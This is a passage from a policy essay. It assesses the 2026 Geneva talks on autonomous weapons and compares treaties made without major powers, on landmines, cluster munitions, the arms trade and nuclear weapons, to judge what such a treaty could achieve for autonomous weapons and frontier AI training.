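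*Armele autonome, în centrul reuniunii ONU la Geneva* (Moise, 2026) describes a Reuters report that could reconcile these accounts. Reuters found that all three supported negotiations but had not decided in advance whether the outcome should be binding. This fits France's September statement that the new mandate could be for negotiating an instrument, but that France would work towards whatever could win consensus. It also fits Politico's account of the November talks, in which France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts and Germany an "international instrument". Both countries probably wanted to negotiate, but neither insisted on a treaty.

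Britain was more reluctant. It isn't on Article 36's list, and in September it asked only for a mandate that could "command broad support". That was much weaker than a call for negotiations, even if British diplomats later accepted the word.

China abstained in the October vote. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". In September, China supported further rules within the convention and a mandate that everyone could accept. The Guardian listed China and Iran, which had also abstained, among the countries that in November supported a new protocol or were open to one. This openness committed China to little, because it could expect Russia and the United States to block a protocol. China's intentions will become clear only if it has to accept or reject a text that the other two are willing to sign.

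### Progress or an empty agreement

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" but also a glass "half full or half empty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). She stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. Thöni said the result showed diplomacy could work even in a deeply divided world. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse, according to the Greek site InfoCom.

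Campaigners harshly criticised the result. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement". Løvold argues that the instrument has no clear content or legal status and that states serious about rules must now pursue them elsewhere. The secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross had already urged governments to prepare a parallel process, like those that produced the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.

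The wording of the mandates since 2013 supports each side in part.

| Year | Task | Subject of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | "Discuss" | "Questions" |
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate" | "Possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate" | "A set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "Elaborate" | "An instrument" |

Russia accepted the same verb in 2026 that it had accepted in 2021, so the long argument over "negotiate" achieved nothing. The last column gives more support to Nakamitsu and Thöni, because the experts now have to produce a whole instrument. The texts have also become more precise. The 2019 principles said that humans must stay responsible, while the 2026 elements describe the weapons and some of the measures that commanders should take. The talks are therefore still moving, by the test for stalling.

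The Geneva talks are moving slowly even by the standards of treaty-making. After thirteen years they have not produced a recommendation for a binding agreement, a step the high seas talks reached in eleven. Obligation and delegation are still at zero, since no state has to follow the elements and no one would check whether it did.

The greater precision may also have changed very little in practice. The elements mostly explain how existing law applies, and the United States wants more of this in the next round. A state that already considers its weapons lawful could accept all of the elements without changing what it does.

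The adoption of the elements is weak evidence that patient negotiation changed the positions of the states that can block agreement. Russia blocked a higher level of discussion in 2018 but accepted work on an instrument in 2026, so it now allows more. However, it says its position has not changed, and it agreed only after other states had removed what it disliked. The United States accepted new language on human judgment and then voted against negotiations. The only large shift was among states with little to give up, dozens of which joined the call for negotiations. The holdouts conceded almost nothing in return.

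Delay may have made the holdouts more reluctant. In 2014 a ban would have required the great powers to give up mostly plans, but by 2028 it might require them to give up weapons, budgets and military units. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, although experts disagree about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous one to kill. Some countries attacked with such weapons may come to want limits, and Ukraine is reportedly open to a protocol, but Russia can still veto one.

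### What the 2028 report would have to contain

The optimists would be right only if the expert group recommended a binding protocol. If it recommended voluntary guidelines or more talks, the process would have stalled, however detailed the accompanying text. If it recommended a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, the result would depend on what the binding part required. A binding part that only repeated that humanitarian law applies would add a formal obligation without requiring armies to change what they do.

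The protocol would therefore also need at least one rule that made some state give up a weapon or practice it would otherwise have kept. A ban on machines that choose people to attack by matching them to a profile would qualify. A duty not to use weapons whose effects their operators cannot predict might also qualify, and it would restore part of what the experts cut in September. To create any oversight, the group would have to add an outside check. At a minimum, the protocol could require states to report how they review new weapons and give a body the power to question those reports.

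Russia and the United States would have to accept all this, since the group works by consensus. If they agreed because years of discussion had changed their view of what their armies need, that would support the gradualists. If they agreed because other states had begun writing a treaty elsewhere and they wanted a say in it, that would be evidence for the power of a credible alternative, which the majority has so far chosen not to create.

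## Treaties made without the states that objected

States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons could write one without Russia or the United States. Governments have bypassed blocked talks before to make treaties on landmines, cluster munitions, the arms trade and nuclear weapons. Supporters of starting with a willing group think such treaties also restrain the states that stay out, while pessimists think they mostly bind states that had little to give up.

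### Two ways around a blocked forum

A group of governments can call its own conference and announce the aim in advance, so a state that rejects the aim can stay away but can't stop the others. Canada did this for antipersonnel landmines. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricted these mines without banning them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. Governments finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and refused to sign when it didn't get them.

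Norway repeated the method for cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. The CCW's 2006 review conference had failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on them. Three months later, 46 governments meeting in Oslo promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008, and they did. To keep the support of America's allies, they let members fight alongside countries that still use the weapons.

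The other option is the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, or by two thirds on important questions. It can adopt a text that a few states have blocked elsewhere, as it did with the nuclear test ban. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty on the last day of a UN conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted it by vote five days later. The Assembly can also call a conference that decides by vote, and one such conference adopted the nuclear weapons ban in 2017.

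| Treaty | Support for the text | Parties, late 2026 | Some of those outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 122 states signed in Ottawa | 162 | US, Russia, China, India |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 107 states adopted it in Dublin | 112 | US, Russia, China, India |
| Arms trade, 2013 | 154 for, 3 against, 23 abstentions | More than 110 | US (signed only), Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | 122 for, 1 against, 1 abstention | 75 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

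The two routes tend to produce different texts. The organisers of the landmine conference could refuse the exceptions the United States wanted, so they got a strict ban, but the United States did not join it. The arms trade negotiators had spent years looking for wording that the largest exporters could accept, so the General Assembly voted on a milder text, and the United States voted for it.

The arms trade vote also succeeded because the treaty could work without the three states that objected. Iran, North Korea and Syria accounted for little of the world's arms trade, so they were not pivotal in Underdal's terms. Their veto came only from the consensus rule, and they lost it when the text moved to another forum. The nine nuclear-armed states, by contrast, are pivotal to nuclear disarmament wherever the talks take place.

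### What the members gave up

The landmine treaty required substantial disarmament even without the great powers. Britain, France and Italy joined although they had all made antipersonnel mines, and members have destroyed more than 55 million of them. Vanguardia's *Revela informe que las muertes por bombas de racimo se triplicaron* reports that 42 members of the cluster munition treaty have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions. No member is confirmed to have used one since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026).

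The Arms Trade Treaty requires less of its members. A government must refuse an export if it knows the buyer would use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians, and must weigh the risk of other serious abuses. But each exporter makes that judgement about its own sales. Britain was a member throughout the war in Yemen and still sold weapons to Saudi Arabia for most of it. The treaty did gain one important member, China, which abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020.

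The states that joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had no nuclear weapons to give up, so the treaty has not removed any warheads. Some members accepted new limits on helping or hosting other states' nuclear forces.

These treaties are binding, but they provide little oversight. Members mainly report on themselves. The landmine treaty lets members send a fact-finding mission, by majority vote, to a member suspected of cheating, but they have never done so. Campaigners do most of the checking and publish an annual survey of every country's conduct. They can embarrass a government, but they have no right to enter a site or impose a penalty.

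### Whether the absent states changed

Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* credits the landmine treaty with helping to end the use of these mines almost everywhere. In their surveys for several years around 2019, campaigners could confirm new use by only one government, Myanmar's. Most states outside the treaty apparently weren't laying mines either.

American policy moved some way towards the treaty. In 2014 President Obama said the United States would not use antipersonnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. Trump dropped that limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022, and Trump dropped it again in 2025. The treaty probably influenced the presidents who wanted to move closer to it, since Obama presented his policy as a step towards joining, but it did not bind their successors.

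Exports are weaker evidence of the treaty's effect because much of the restraint came before it. The United States banned landmine exports in 1992. Egypt, which never joined the treaty, says it stopped producing and exporting landmines in the 1980s, according to UNODA's (2025) table of positions. The treaty may still have kept such policies in place.

The cluster munitions treaty had the clearest effect on a company. In 2016 the last American manufacturer, Textron, announced that it would stop making the weapons, citing a lack of orders and the political difficulty of getting export approval. Norway's state investment fund had already sold its shares in Textron over the weapons. However, Textron could leave the business fairly easily because it also made aircraft and many other products.

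Production of cluster munitions has since increased elsewhere. The campaigners' 2026 survey found new production in nine countries, including China, Russia and South Korea, according to The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has since agreed a three-year contract with the United States.

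Five states outside the treaty used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026: Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest total on record. Human Rights Watch reports that the United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine.

Landmines show a similar reversal. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years. Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the mine ban treaty, account for half of that total, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Researchers also found signs that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. The treaty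 doesn't ban antivehicle mines, but the system in question was designed to scatter antipersonnel mines along with them.

The good record of the 2010s may therefore mean that the treaties made these weapons shameful, or that few armies needed them while large wars between states were rare. The return of such a war in 2022 favours the second explanation, though not completely, because many governments outside the treaties still avoid the weapons, and those that use them often deny it or promise to be careful.

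The nuclear ban has achieved much less. At its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, the head of the campaign behind it said the meeting had influenced Britain and France. Her examples in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026) were a British inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a wider French compensation law for test victims, both of which concern tests that ended decades ago. The world still has more than 12,000 warheads, and the president of the General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026).

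### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first member to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls these five exits the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

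Now that the treaty no longer binds them, Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Polish order alone would equal more than a quarter of all the mines members have destroyed since the treaty began.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It tried to suspend the treaty instead and has been making and using antipersonnel mines. The other members ruled that the treaty does not allow a suspension, but Ukraine has carried on without penalty.

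Russia never joined the landmine treaty, so its neighbours had given up a weapon that their most likely attacker kept. They accepted this in peacetime but stopped accepting it when they felt threatened. This is a serious problem for the view that a willing group should begin. The sequential model assumes that outsiders will come to share the members' aims, but in this case the members came to want the weapon that Russia had kept.

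The damage has been limited. Five of the 167 members left, while the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined in 2025 and 2026. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in both treaties. The five states gave formal notice and waited six months before leaving. This suggests that they took the obligation seriously while it lasted, because they would have had no reason to withdraw from a mere declaration.

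A treaty made without the great powers can also make a later deal with them harder. In 2011 the United States and other large producers supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, objected because they feared the protocol would legitimise newer cluster munitions, and the talks collapsed. This protected the stricter standard, but it left the United States and Russia free to keep even their oldest cluster munitions.

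### Autonomous weapons

How much a treaty achieves without the strongest states seems to depend on how much of the activity its members control, whether they can disadvantage states that stay out, and whether anyone can detect violations. For autonomous weapons, the first condition is moderately favorable and the other two are less so.

A treaty among the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in November would leave out the United States, Russia and Israel, so it would not cover much of the current development of autonomous weapons. But armed drones are far cheaper than nuclear weapons, and many more governments will be able to make autonomous ones. If the treaty's members promised never to acquire autonomous drones and made it a crime for their companies to sell them, they could slow the spread of these weapons to smaller armies and armed groups.

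A treaty on autonomous weapons would be worth much more if a few producers joined. Britain, France and Germany made the cluster munition treaty more significant because each had such weapons to destroy. None of the three has insisted on a treaty for autonomous weapons. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states would probably be even harder to recruit, since they have just left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of Russia.

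Members could put pressure on states that stay out by refusing to export sensors and other parts to them, or by keeping autonomous weapons off bases on members' territory. American allies would resist the restriction on bases, and might insist on another clause that lets them fight alongside non-members. Investor pressure would also have less effect than it had on Textron, because a drone company whose main product is autonomy can't drop it and rely on helicopter sales as Textron could.

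The greatest difficulty is detecting violations. A landmine shows that somebody laid it, and unexploded bomblets identify the weapon that scattered them. But the same drone can attack under an operator's control or by itself. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always reveal how involved humans were in an attack. Investigators might learn from wreckage whether a drone had a link to an operator, but not whether the operator used that link.

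A treaty could partly solve this by requiring members to record who approved each attack and show the record to investigators. States outside the treaty would not have to keep such records, but refusing to produce any might come to look suspicious. However, a government can fake a record more easily than it can hide a minefield, and the expectation that states keep these records would take years to establish.

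A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably achieve less than the landmine treaty did at its best, but considerably more than the nuclear weapons ban. It is worth having if at least some producers join. Without them, it would mainly help prevent other states from buying the weapons later.

### Frontier models

Training the most capable AI models is much closer to the nuclear case. If treaty members did 2 percent of the world's frontier training and stopped completely, total training would fall by 2 percent, provided outsiders did not expand to fill the gap. If the treaty also led outsiders to cut their training by a fifth, the total would fall by about 22 percent. Nearly all of the reduction would have to come from states that had refused to join. If members instead did half the training, their own halt would account for most of the reduction.

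The earlier treaties give little reason to expect a change that large. They had the most influence on states that hadn't joined when the weapon had modest military value, its victims were visible and it was easy to give up. Frontier AI training meets none of these conditions. Outside observers can't easily see what a data centre is doing, and a leading AI company that stopped training better models would lose most of its business.

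A treaty without the objecting states is better suited to regulating the models that companies sell. Members can see when a model is released and test it. They can also deny it access to their markets, a form of leverage that members of the nuclear ban treaty don't have over arsenals. But such rules would not cover models that a company trains and keeps for its own use.

A General Assembly vote could produce a text on frontier AI quickly, but recent votes suggest that a more demanding text would get less support. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The same day, a resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI passed 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions.

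Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against that demand, including the United States, Britain and France, which had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected less to the principle than to a majority made up of states without nuclear weapons setting terms for those that have them. The United States would probably react the same way if a majority made up of states without frontier AI companies tried to set terms for those that have them.

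### Proposals since the Geneva conference

The failure in Geneva has revived calls, from Løvold and others, to leave the CCW. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials also think states should be prepared to consider an outside process. The Red Cross was less direct, saying in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that governments "must find a way to deliver" on the October vote in which 163 states called for negotiations.

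The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, wants governments to use the mandate they have. She urged them to start work the following Monday on the strongest instrument they could get, the Los Angeles Times reports. On 4 December, the members of the nuclear ban treaty made a related appeal, calling on the nuclear powers to keep humans in control of their weapons. No government appears to have offered by that date to host a treaty conference on autonomous weapons.

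A government could support the resolution, as 163 did, and still oppose moving the talks out of the CCW, because the resolution asked the CCW itself to advance to negotiations. Russia has treated even discussion in the Assembly as a threat to the CCW. In 2023 it complained that the first resolution on the subject sought to undermine the CCW's work, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. By contrast, Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) argued that the CCW's long mandate was meant to keep work from developing in the Assembly. The new mandate gives cautious governments a reason to wait until 2028.

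Similar calls in 2021 failed. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) said countries should negotiate elsewhere, but five years later the organisation was again asking for a protocol inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Canada, on landmines, and Norway, on cluster munitions, each started treaty talks outside the CCW within months of a disappointing result there. If no government does the same for autonomous weapons by the end of 2027, the comparison with landmines will look weak.

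If a group does write a treaty, a producer that joins and gives up a weapon it had planned to field would be better evidence of who was right than the number of signatures, which will show little. So would an outsider that cancels a weapon and names the treaty as a reason. For frontier AI, the equivalent would be an American or Chinese company that delays a model worldwide because it failed a test the members require. The strongest evidence in favor of such a treaty would be a member that stays in despite feeling threatened by a state outside it.

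Pessimists about step-by-step agreements would be right if almost all of a treaty's members lacked the weapons or AI models it covered, and the few that had them left once they began to worry about a rival's advantage. Such a treaty could still help victims and preserve a standard for a later government to adopt, but it would not have limited the states whose conduct prompted it.
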